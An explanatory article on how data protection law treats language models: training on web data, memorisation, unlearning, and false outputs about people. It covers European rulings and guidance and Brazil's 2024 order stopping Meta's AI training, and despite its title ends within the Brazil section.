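# What data protection laws in Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Korea, Japan and China require of deployed language models

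## Where a language model handles personal data

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. By March 2025, 172 countries had such a law, beginning with Sweden in 1973 (Greenleaf, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). Legislators wrote most of these laws before chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, much of it about people.

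Several data protection laws outside Europe and North America borrow heavily from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since 2018, so the label "non-Western" describes little about them beyond geography. According to the think tank CEPA, they borrow from it because many governments share Europe's concerns and want data to keep flowing to and from Europe. Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Korea, Japan and China are useful to compare because they are home to more than two in five of the world's people and disagree on matters that a chatbot company cannot avoid, such as whether the law protects personal data that anyone can read on the open web. They also differ in how much their regulators have done.

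### The legal terms

Personal data, which some statutes call "personal information", are information about an identified or identifiable living person. A name is usually enough to identify someone, but a job title and a town may also be enough if only one person fits both. The information need not be secret or true. Publicly available data are personal data that anyone can read, for example on a website. Sensitive data are categories of personal data that get stricter protection, such as health, religion or biometrics, and each country has its own list.

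The law calls almost anything done with personal data "processing", including collecting and storing them. The controller is whoever decides why and how this happens. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf, as a hosting company does. The data subject is the person the data are about. (In India's statute the controller is a "data fiduciary" and the data subject a "data principal".)

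Many of these laws require a controller to have a legal basis, which is a ground on which the law permits it to process personal data. Consent is the best known, and a contract with the person is another. A third, legitimate interests, doesn't require consent but depends on weighing the controller's purpose against the data subject's rights. This basis is important to companies that cannot ask millions of strangers for permission. Under purpose limitation, a controller that collected data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one.

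Data subjects have rights of access, correction, deletion and objection against the controller, though not every country grants all four and each country sets its own exceptions. Access means finding out what data the controller holds about them and getting a copy. Objection means telling the controller to stop a particular use.

### From the web page to the conversation log

Developers start work on a model by collecting text. They run crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, and license other text from its owners. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines 28 policy documents from six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All but Amazon acknowledged training on publicly available web data, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also reported licensing data from others. Bulk crawls inevitably collect personal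 data from staff pages, court reports and old forum posts. Collecting this data counts as processing, even before any model exists, and the people concerned seldom know about it.

Training turns the text into numbers. Software first splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then predicts the next token, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) to make the right token slightly more likely. This loop runs thousands or millions of times (Barberá, 2025, *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, commissioned that report, but it does not necessarily reflect the Board's official position. Training produces a file of billions of weights, and nobody can open it and identify which part came from a particular page.

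Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller and more carefully chosen material. Users' conversations are an attractive source. King and colleagues found that all six developers appear to train on consumers' chats by default, and Anthropic announced its move to that default in August 2025. Business customers' chats are usually excluded by default. Google reserved the right to train on files that users attach, while Microsoft excluded their contents and committed to removing names, phone numbers and sensitive data from chats before training. Training on chats raises a purpose limitation problem, because people type a question to get an answer, not to improve a product.

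A deployed model's output can contain personal data because the model reproduces something from its training data or because it infers something about a person. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse et al., 2026) reports two user studies with 458 participants, in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, predicted 11 of 50 features of everyday people with at least 60% accuracy. Some of these predictions may not require knowledge of the individual, because a name alone often hints at sex or origin.

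The model may also make up personal details. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) gave one small open model 5,000 prompts designed to draw out contact details. On average, it produced 1,632 different strings formatted as email addresses, of which only 27 matched real addresses in the part of the training data that the researchers could check. The check may have missed other real addresses, but most of the strings appear to be invented, and a reader can't tell from the output which are real.

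Many chatbots now search the web while they answer. The system sends a query to a search engine and copies the pages it finds into the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. A chatbot can therefore describe a person in detail even if the developer removed all of that person's data from the training set. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a search agent that assembles a profile of a person from public pages, starting with little more than a name and an employer. It was over 90% accurate, and each profile took less than ten minutes and cost under three dollars.

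Finally, the conversation log stores prompts, uploads, answers and technical data about the session. When the developer hosts the model, as Barberá describes, the user's text goes to the developer's servers, and the developer may store both question and answer to find errors or build later training sets. Retention periods vary by company. In the policies that King and colleagues read, Google kept Gemini conversations for 18 months by default, but for three years if a person had reviewed them, while Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise. These logs can reveal more than a form or a search history because people explain themselves to a chatbot. For example, someone who mentions an illness may go on to describe how they got it.

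### Developer and deployer

A company that trains a model and runs its own chatbot is the controller at each of these stages. Often, though, the developer sells access to a second company, the deployer, which puts the chatbot on its own site under its own name. If an airline does this for customer service, a passenger's message goes to the airline's chatbot and then to the developer's servers.

According to Barberá, the deployer is typically the controller of the conversations under the GDPR, because it decides what the chatbot is for and what happens to customers' questions. The developer is a processor while it only handles those questions on the deployer's instructions. If it keeps them for its own purposes, such as retraining, it also becomes a controller, and Barberá suggests that the two may then be better described as joint controllers. The developer's role therefore depends largely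 on whether it may train on the deployer's traffic, which is one reason the business default matters.

If the deployer instead downloads a model with openly published weights and runs it on its own machines, the developer usually sees none of the conversations, and the deployer alone is responsible for them. The developer chose the training data, so it remains the natural controller for that earlier stage. Barberá cautions that the roles depend on the facts of the case, and a regulator may not accept those assigned in a contract.

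### What the weights retain

A model memorises training text when it retains the text closely enough to reproduce it. How often this happens to personal data is disputed, but the best-established factor is how many times the data is repeated in the training text. Makhlouf and colleagues tested seven open models of up to six billion parameters, all trained on a collection that includes the published emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. Across 63 runs, they recovered 3 of the 1,806 email addresses that occur once in the data and 1,191 (27%) of the 4,422 that occur fifty times or more. They recovered more addresses from larger models.

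*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) controlled the conditions more tightly by training its own models on data that included planted biographies, some appearing once and others up to 256 times. When a prompt contained most of a biography, the eight-billion-parameter model could supply the missing detail with close to 100% accuracy after only 16 copies. It did much worse when given just the name. Memorisation was also weaker when the same number of copies appeared in a larger body of text, and a smaller model no longer retained biographies that had appeared only in the first quarter of its training. Today's commercial models are far bigger than any in these studies, which should increase memorisation, but they also learn from far more text, which should reduce it. The studies do not establish which effect is larger.

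Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, think that much of the earlier evidence for memorisation shows only that models can guess. If an email address consists of a first name, a surname and a hospital's domain, a model that has the name in its prompt can work out the rest. When they repeated the usual tests in 32 languages and counted only cases where the prompt gave away little of the answer, recovery fell to almost nothing. This is a serious correction, but it does not easily explain all of the Enron results, where a blank email header with no name in it was often the most effective prompt. Memorisation probably poses little risk to a person who appears on one obscure page, but the risk is greater for someone whose details recur across hundreds of pages.

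Suppose that such a person asks for deletion. The developer can remove the page from its dataset in moments, but by then training has already adjusted the weights, and the effect of that page is mixed with the effect of everything else. The sure remedy is to train the model again without the page, and no developer can afford to do that for each request. A filter that checks answers before users see them is much cheaper. It leaves the weights as they were. (Whether the weights are themselves personal data is a separate legal question.)

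Unlearning is a short burst of further training intended to make a model lose specified information. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested how well it works. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a postcode and a social insurance number, and wrote 6,400 questions and answers about them. They trained two open models on this material until the models had memorised it, then used five unlearning methods to remove selected items.

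The removal often appeared to work. A model treated with one method, for example, produced nonsense when asked for the erased postcodes. But that method works by making the correct answer improbable, so the researchers took the letter or digit that the model rated least likely at each position in the postcode. This recovered about 97% of the erased characters, though the test covered only five people's postcodes. Another method trains the model to reply that it does not know. When the researchers allowed that model to answer only in digits that could form a plausible year, its error score on erased birth years fell from 0.82 to 0.03, where zero is a perfect answer. One of the five methods resisted recovery better, though a wider search still found traces of the erased data. The researchers recovered nothing from a comparison model that had never seen the erased items.

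Unlike a member of the public, Hu and colleagues could read the models' internal probabilities, knew the format of the data they were looking for, and had trained the models to memorise it. Unlearning may therefore be enough to stop ordinary users of a hosted chatbot from extracting personal data. But it is weak evidence that a developer has erased the data, and even weaker evidence when anyone can download the model's weights.

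### The doctor and the letter

An invented case makes the six laws easier to compare. A company trains a language model and runs a chatbot on it. It has no office, staff or servers in the country concerned, but people there can open an account and use the chatbot in their own language. The company's crawler has copied a local clinic's web page, which gives a doctor's name, specialty and place of work. Somebody asks the chatbot about this doctor, and it falsely answers that the medical board once suspended the doctor for malpractice.

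Another resident pastes in a hospital letter about their own diagnosis and asks what it means. The company stores the conversation, and its default settings allow it to train on what users type. Three months later, the resident asks the company to delete the letter.

The first question is whether the country's law applies to the company. A law that applies to companies with no presence in the country is said to have extraterritorial reach. If the law does apply, the next question is whether the company needed a legal basis to copy the clinic's page and train on it, even though the page was publicly available. The doctor never dealt with the company and may not know it exists.

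The doctor can invoke the right of correction, or perhaps deletion, against the false answer. But there may be no wrong entry to correct, because the clinic's page was accurate and the model may have generated the claim about a suspension without any source. The company can filter answers about the doctor or try to retrain the model, and a regulator would have to decide whether that is enough.

The letter contains sensitive data that the resident provided for one purpose and the company may have used for another. Deleting the letter from the log is routine, but if the company has already trained a model on it, the deletion request raises the same difficulty as the postcodes.

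## The European analysis used for comparison

Each EU country has a data protection authority that enforces the GDPR, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The regulation has no provisions written for language models, so the authorities apply its general rules, and by 2024 they had not agreed on how to do so. That September the Irish authority, which supervises many American technology companies because their EU headquarters are in Ireland, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common position. The EDPB replied in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion is guidance for the national authorities, which still decide each case on its facts.

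### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not cover anonymous information. If a model's weights were anonymous, nobody could use the GDPR to demand access to them or deletion from them.

According to the EDPB, a company cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It has to show that, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract that person's data directly from the weights or obtain it by prompting the model, even by accident. The data protection authority must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data, given the cost, the time and the current technology. It should also consider people who were never supposed to have the model.

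A model that anyone can download therefore faces a stricter standard than one that only a company's employees can access. Output filters count for less if outsiders can access the weights. Testing a model against known attacks helps, but a good result shows only that the model resists those attacks. If the company's documents do not support its claim, the authority may find that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

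The EDPB also said that some kinds of models can never be anonymous, including any model designed to reply with personal data from its training when someone asks about a specific person. That arguably describes most general chatbots, since their developers want them to answer questions about politicians and actors. The EDPB did not say whether it meant to include them.

### The dispute over the weights

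The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information had already taken the opposite view that July, arguing in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model stores no personal data. The Commissioner reasoned that the name "Mia Müller" reaches the model as the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which is about anybody. On this view, the weights reflect only how such tokens follow one another across the whole body of text. They capture that "ller" often comes after "Mü" in German, but contain no information about a particular woman called Mia Müller.

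The Commissioner contrasted tokens with information that the EU's Court of Justice has accepted as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Unlike a token, each of these points to a particular person or to something connected with that person.

Researchers do extract personal data from models. The Commissioner answered that a plausible output may be a coincidence, and that confirming a real leak takes expertise, money and a copy of the training data. Under EU case law, a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort. An attack on a model might take disproportionate effort, and it might also be unlawful, because overcoming the model's safeguards could be an offence under German law. Denmark's data protection authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical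 report.

The argument from tokens seems too broad, because it would also apply to a word processor file. The file stores "Mia Müller" as a string of numbers, none of which is about anybody, yet a letter about her is plainly personal data. Whether a file contains personal data depends on what a reader can get out of the whole file. The EDPB reasoned in much the same way that information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it, and that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), likewise accepts that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. Even one recoverable home address is personal data, although the Hamburg Commissioner was right that nobody can reconstruct an entire training set from the weights. For well-known people, an ordinary question is enough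 to retrieve personal data from a model.

*Language models with and without personal data*, by the law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It argues that a model contains only the few personal data it memorised because they occurred often in training, and that it takes the right prompt to extract them. On this view, whether the weights count as personal data depends on whether a user of that particular system is likely to write such a prompt. This position fits the memorisation studies best, but it would be awkward to apply because the same file would hold the personal data of some people in the training set and not of others.

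### What *EDPS v SRB* changed

In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on pseudonymised data, in which codes or other substitutes replace names so that identifying anyone takes extra information. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the SRB had not told these people who would receive their data.

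*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerns whether pseudonymised data are still personal data when a controller sends them to somebody else. The Court of Justice of the EU held that they may not be personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable way to identify the people concerned. They were still personal data for the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which held the key, so the SRB still had a duty to inform those people. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation and the GDPR define personal data identically, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

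Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, describes the court's approach as relative, meaning that whether data is personal depends on who holds it. This suggests that a language model's weights could be personal data for the developer, which has the training set and can check what the model reproduces, but not for a company that downloads the weights and cannot identify anyone from them.

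The ruling did not concern AI, and the comparison is limited. Developers that train on web pages usually leave the names in. If the model then names a person in an answer, the deployer can identify them without a key. The ruling also does not settle the matter in Hamburg's favour. The Hamburg Commissioner argued mainly that weights do not relate to any person, which would make a company's means of identification irrelevant. The court's reasoning about recipients concerned only those means, so it gives more support to Hamburg's secondary point, that extraction may take disproportionate effort.

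### Training on legitimate interests

Whether or not a model's weights count as personal data, a company needs a legal basis to copy web pages that name people, because the GDPR has no general exemption for publicly available data. In practice, companies rely on legitimate interests, which the EDPB accepts in principle if the company passes a three-step test.

The company must first identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. This is rarely difficult, and the EDPB gives developing a conversational assistant as an example. Second, the processing must be necessary, which rules out using any personal data the company could do without and still achieve its purpose just as well. Finally, the rights and interests of the people whose data it processes must not outweigh the company's interest.

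Most of the argument is about this last step. The authority considers how private the data are, how much the company collected, what could happen to people as a result and what they could reasonably expect. If the data were public, that counts in the company's favour, but it does not decide the matter, because people may not know that their data are online. Mentioning AI training in a privacy policy is not enough to make people expect it.

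If people's interests would otherwise outweigh a company's, the company can add safeguards that go beyond what the GDPR already requires to shift the balance. It might replace names and email addresses with fake ones before training, or skip websites that disallow crawling. It might also wait between collecting the data and using them, so that people can opt out without giving a reason. The ordinary right to object is narrower, because people must rely on their particular situation and the company may refuse if it shows compelling grounds that override their interests.

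The higher regional court in Cologne applied this kind of analysis in May 2025. Meta had announced that it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users, and a German consumer association sought an injunction to stop it. The court refused, although Brazil's data protection authority had halted similar training by Meta the year before. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. It also gave weight to the posts already being public, and to Meta having told users about its plans and let them object or make their posts private. The court read the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data generously, holding that for third parties' data in this kind of training it applies only once the person concerned asks for removal. The court examined the law only summarily in these interim proceedings, so a full trial could still end differently.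 The reasoning also helps Meta more than a company that crawls the web, because Meta could notify its own users.

### If the training was unlawful

According to the EDPB, if an authority finds that a developer had no legal basis for its training data, it can fine the developer or order it to erase the data concerned. If erasing only that data is not possible, the authority can order the erasure of the whole dataset or even of the model, as long as the measure is proportionate. It may take into account whether the developer could fix the problem by retraining.

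Whether the chatbot may keep running in the meantime depends on whether its weights still contain personal data. If they do, the unlawful training counts against the developer when it claims a legitimate interest in operating the model. A second company that deploys the model should have checked where the training data came from and whether an authority or court had already found a breach. How thoroughly it has to check depends on the risk to the people in the data. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training does not affect whether it may keep running. The developer can still face a penalty for the training.

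In the Hamburg Commissioner's view, a model never contains personal data, so a developer's breach in training cannot affect whether another company may use the model. This is probably the most important practical difference between the two positions for an airline that buys a chatbot from a developer.

### False answers

The GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. In April 2024 noyb, a campaign group in Vienna, relied on this principle in a complaint against OpenAI to Austria's data protection authority. It complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the same person.

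A second complaint followed in March 2025 in Norway, where the GDPR also applies. A man had asked ChatGPT about himself, and its answer falsely stated that he had murdered two of his children. The answer also included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. ChatGPT later began to search the web for information about people and stopped repeating the story. noyb argued that this was not enough, because the false information might still be in the model.

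European authorities agree more about a chatbot's outputs than about the model's weights. Even the Hamburg Commissioner accepts that people can demand correction of false output about them, though not of the model. A task force of European authorities concluded in 2024 that a company's "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", as quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*.

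What a correction has to achieve is still unsettled. A filter is easier to defend as a reasonable step if the model generated the false claim itself than if it memorised the claim from a newspaper report. Either way, the filter has to work when the user rephrases the question, and ideally it should not remove the person from every other answer.

### The Italian fine and the Rome judgment

Italy's authority, the Garante, went further than any other. In March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations, as PPC Land recounts in *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Within days the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April, on conditions that included a public information campaign. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign across radio, television,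 newspapers and the internet.

According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante accused OpenAI of failing to report the March 2023 data breach, failing to identify a legal basis before it began training, and giving people too little information. The Garante also objected that OpenAI did not verify users' ages and had not carried out the information campaign ordered in 2023.

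The court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and a year later annulled the whole decision on jurisdictional grounds alone. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the EU country where a company has its main or only establishment normally supervises the company's processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no such establishment when ChatGPT launched, but in February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as one. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that OpenAI had completed before then, and sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The court held that the Garante should have handed over the entire case, because it had not yet made a final decision.

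The judge therefore never considered whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training. Losing the Italian decision was still a serious setback for enforcement. It had been the only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI in Europe, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). By March 2026, the European analysis rested on guidance and interim rulings, and no penalty remained in force.

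### The proposal to change the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an Article 88c to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The article would recognise the development and operation of AI as a possible legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, companies would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests, and people would gain an unconditional right to object.

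The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first opposed the new article in a draft from April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October, however, the Council agreed on a position that includes a version of the rule, now called Article 88bis, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against the position as a whole, as Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

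The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it negotiate a final text with the Council. Shortly before the Council's agreement, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were far apart. Part of the confusion about the proposal's status comes from a separate amendment to the EU's AI Act, which came out of the same package and has been in force since July 2026. That amendment mainly postponed AI Act deadlines and did not give companies a legal basis under the GDPR for training on personal data.

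Commentators disagree about how much the Council's version would change. The German news site KIberblick, in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), reads it as confirming what many developers already do, with the balancing test still in place. The group noyb thinks companies' interests would automatically prevail, and in its *AI* (2026) Schrems therefore called the version "a digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb also points out that the Council's safeguards mostly refer to existing duties, including the ordinary right to object. The think tank CERRE had assessed the Commission's version more favourably in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), counting the end of legal uncertainty as a real gain.

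The Council would allow sensitive data in training sets only as incidental remnants. According to KIberblick, a company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The Council would also add a version of the *EDPS v SRB* rule on pseudonymised data to the GDPR.

### The GDPR's answer to the doctor and the letter

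The company in the invented example has no office in the EU, but the GDPR applies to companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU, even for free. It clearly covers the resident's conversation. It probably also covers training on the clinic's page, since the training makes the service possible, although OpenAI contested the GDPR's application to its early period and the Tribunale di Roma left open how closely the processing must be connected to the service. Because the company has no EU establishment, it also has no lead authority and could face a separate investigation in every member state.

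The company needs a legal basis to copy the clinic's page, and legitimate interests may well provide one. The page contains only professional details that the clinic published for patients to find, which favours the company. However, the doctor has no relationship with the company and probably does not know that it copied the page. The GDPR normally requires a controller to inform people when it obtains their data from another source. It makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB wants authorities to apply that exception strictly.

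The false claim about a suspension is the easiest part of the doctor's case. It is inaccurate personal data, and the doctor can demand that the chatbot stop producing it. A reliable filter might be enough to meet that demand, especially if the model invented the claim, but a disclaimer that the chatbot can make mistakes probably would not be.

The company is in a weaker position over the hospital letter. The GDPR bans processing health data unless an exception applies, and the obvious one here is explicit consent. The resident may have given explicit consent for the letter to be used to explain the diagnosis, if the company asked properly. But a default setting that permits training is not explicit consent to train on a medical letter. The Council's proposed exception might help if the letter entered the training set by accident, but the company would still have to delete the letter once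 it found out.

When the resident asks for deletion, the company must remove the letter from the conversation log and any training set, and it normally has a month to respond. If it has already trained a model on the letter, its further duties depend on whether the weights contain personal data, which is disputed. The request doesn't extend to the model on Hamburg's view. On the EDPB's view, the resident can also demand erasure from the model unless the company proves that the model is anonymous, and an authority could in principle order retraining. An authority would probably find retraining disproportionate for a single letter used once in training, and accept the deletions and a filter instead.

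## Brazil: the order that stopped Meta from training on user posts

In July 2024, five months before the EDPB issued its opinion, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training AI on the personal data of people in Brazil. It acted under the LGPD, the country's 2018 general data protection law. The law broadly follows the GDPR but treats sensitive data more strictly and has its own rules for publicly available data.

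### The LGPD's rules on training

Article 3 of Brazil's *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2018, consolidated text) applies the law to a company anywhere in the world if it offers goods or services in Brazil, processes data about people located there, or collected the data while they were there. The GDPR covers a company without an EU establishment only if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour. Brazil's wording is broader. A foreign developer that copies a web page about somebody in Brazil is processing that person's data, so the law applies to it.

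Article 7 lists ten legal bases, but only two, consent and legitimate interests, suit a company that trains language models. The research basis covers only studies by public or non-profit research bodies headquartered in Brazil. The contract basis applies only when the company needs to process a person's data for a contract with that person.

Under Article 10, a company that relies on legitimate interests must have a legitimate purpose based on a concrete situation. It may use only the data strictly necessary for that purpose, and it must be open about the processing and respect people's legitimate expectations. The ANPD may ask the company for an impact assessment that describes the risks and what the company does to reduce them.

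A company cannot rely on legitimate interests to process sensitive data. Article 11 requires specific consent, separate from other terms, unless the processing is indispensable for one of a short list of purposes, such as a legal duty or medical care. None of these purposes covers training a general chatbot. The article also applies to any processing that reveals sensitive data and may harm the person, so it could cover a photograph of a religious ceremony even if the caption doesn't mention anyone's faith. The GDPR has a similar ban but, unlike Article 11, makes an exception for sensitive data that people have manifestly made public themselves.

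Article 14 requires companies to handle the data of children (under 12 in Brazilian law) and adolescents (12 to 17) in the young person's best interest. It also requires a parent's specific consent for children's data, which seems to rule out legitimate interests as a legal basis. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, the ANPD lets companies rely on legitimate interests if they document how they weighed their own interest against the child's.

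Under Article 7, a company doesn't need consent to use data that people have manifestly made public themselves, although those people keep their other rights and the law's general principles still apply. If the data became public in some other way, the company must consider the purpose, good faith and public interest that justified making them available. A 2019 amendment lets companies use both kinds of data for new purposes, as long as those purposes are legitimate and specific and people keep their rights.

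It is unclear whether the waiver of consent is a legal basis in itself. The text removes only the need for consent, so the safer reading is that a company still needs another basis, such as legitimate interests. Serpro, a state-owned IT company, says in *O que são dados públicos, segundo a LGPD* that an organisation also needs fresh consent to share such data with others, unless an exception applies. This would seriously hinder anyone who sells scraped datasets. Serpro's reading is probably too strict, however, because the statute imposes that duty on controllers that obtained the data by consent in the first place.

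### From the announcement to the ban

On 22 May 2024, Meta announced on its Brazilian blog that it might use public posts, photos and captions for its generative AI features (The Brazilian Report, 2024). The new privacy policy was to take effect on 26 June. Meta told users in the EU and the UK about the same change on 4 June, by email and in its apps, according to a complaint by the Brazilian consumer group Idec (2024). *O caso ANPD v. Meta* (Lima and Augustini) reports that Meta suspended its European plans on 14 June after the Irish authority objected. Meta went ahead in Brazil, and Idec complained to the ANPD on the day the policy took effect.

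On 2 July the ANPD ordered Meta to suspend the part of the policy on training generative AI, as well as the training itself. The order covered all of Meta's products, according to the law firm Campos Thomaz's *ANPD determina suspensão cautelar do tratamento de dados pessoais* (2024), and protected non-users as well as users. Meta had five working days to certify that it had stopped, and would owe R$50,000 (then about $8,800) for each day it failed to comply. A year of noncompliance would have cost about R$18 million, which is very little for a company of Meta's size.

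The order was a preventive measure, which the ANPD can take during an inspection if it sees a risk of serious harm. Its findings were provisional, and Meta disputed them, saying that its practices were transparent and complied with Brazilian law, according to Digital Watch's *Brazil halts Meta's new privacy policy for AI training*. BOOM's *Meta Faces Suspension Of AI Privacy Policy In Brazil* reports that the company also called the order a "setback for innovation" that would delay the benefits of AI.

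Meta then asked the ANPD to lift the suspension or at least give it more time. On 10 July the board refused to lift it, because Meta had proposed safeguards without giving a date for them or showing that any were in place. The board accepted that Meta could not confirm by the original deadline that all the processing had stopped. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Upheld preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*, the board gave Meta five more working days.

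### What the ANPD objected to

Meta relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis for the training. Director Miriam Wimmer, whose written vote the board adopted, found "strong indications" that this basis did not cover it. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota 004.2024. Decisao da ANPD sobre IA generativa* (2024) quotes this finding with approval. One of Wimmer's reasons was that photos, videos and posts can reveal a person's politics, religion or sex life. Such material counts as sensitive data, which companies cannot process on the basis of legitimate interests.

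Read literally, Article 11 would stop not only Meta but almost any company from training a large language model on web data about people in Brazil. Any large collection of web text includes remarks about people's health, faith or politics, and a developer can neither ask all of those people for consent nor reliably remove every such remark. For data that merely hint at something sensitive, a developer might argue that the article applies only if the processing may cause harm, and that one remark among billions of pages rarely does. That argument doesn't cover a post in which someone states their religion outright.

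Wimmer also considered what users could have expected. They had mostly posted to keep in touch with friends and family, often years before Meta announced any plan to train AI on their posts. The argument is strongest for those old posts and much weaker for posts published after Meta has clearly explained its plans. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the ANPD didn't say whether expectations would differ for data from other websites, which are the usual source of a language model's training data.

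The third objection was that Meta had not been transparent. Brazilians could learn about the change only from Meta's online Privacy Centre, whereas Meta had written to its European users. The ANPD held that a company relying on legitimate interests must clearly explain the purpose and duration of the processing and how people can exercise their rights. Its inspectors thought the problem was worse for people without a Meta account, who may appear in a friend's photo but have no reason to read Meta's privacy policy.

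Opting out was also difficult. Lima and Augustini list eight steps that an Instagram user in Brazil had to take, compared with three clicks in the EU. The user had to go from the profile menu through the "About" page and the privacy policy to a separate article on generative AI, which linked to a form, and then explain why they objected. In 2021, after reviewing a change to WhatsApp's privacy policy, the ANPD had already recommended that Meta make it easier for people to exercise their rights.

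The LGPD supports this objection less than the GDPR would. Under Article 18, people can object to processing done without their consent only if the company is breaking the law, whereas the GDPR's right to object does not depend on a breach. The ANPD in effect avoided this limit by treating an easy opt-out as one of the conditions for relying on legitimate interests.

Finally, Meta had not explained how the training served the interests of children and adolescents, and it had described no safeguards for them. Lima and Augustini read the vote as also faulting Meta for a lack of parental consent, while the Future of Privacy Forum mentions only the missing balancing test. The difference matters because no developer could get consent from the parents of every child who appears in its training data.

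### The plan that ended the ban

On 30 August the board approved a compliance plan and let Meta resume training on adults' data. Meta promised to notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before training began. It also promised to rewrite its privacy notice, shorten the route to the opt-out form and open the form to people without an account. During the first phase of training, it would pseudonymise data, and it would protect the data against attempts to re-identify people. Meta also agreed not to use data from minors' accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert. The notices started going out on 3 September, according to Reuters' *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024).

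The plan dealt with the objections about notice and opting out but did much less about the legal basis. A post about somebody's religion is still sensitive personal data after Meta emails the user, and a user who ignores the email has not given the specific consent that Article 11 requires. Excluding minors' accounts also does not cover the photos of children that parents post on their own accounts.

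The board lifted the ban because it no longer saw an immediate risk of serious harm, so Meta could resume training without any finding that the training was lawful. The board left the question of legitimate interests for the rest of the inspection, which the ANPD (2025) still treated as open in a technical note on who may take part in such cases. It did not say whether Meta had already trained on Brazilians' posts before the ban, or what should happen to that data.

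### How far the ANPD and the EDPB agree

The two authorities largely agree about legitimate interests, including how much weight to give people's reasonable expectations. Meta's Brazilian plan also included pseudonymisation and 30 days' notice, which resemble safeguards that the EDPB suggests.

The European and Brazilian analyses differ most on sensitive data. The EDPB's opinion did not analyse the GDPR's ban on processing such data, and the Cologne court later interpreted that ban leniently in Meta's case. The ANPD cited Brazil's equivalent rule as one of its main reasons for stopping Meta. If it maintained that view in a final decision, Brazilian law would be considerably stricter than the European analysis. But its approval of the compliance plan suggests that it may be looking for a way to allow training with safeguards.

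The EDPB also dealt with the finished model, which the ANPD's decisions on Meta do not cover. Under Article 12 of the LGPD, anonymised data count as personal if someone could reverse the anonymisation with reasonable effort, given the cost, time and available technology. The article also refers to a company's "own means", so a developer might argue that attacks by outsiders should not count, although the EDPB's test for anonymity expressly includes such attacks.

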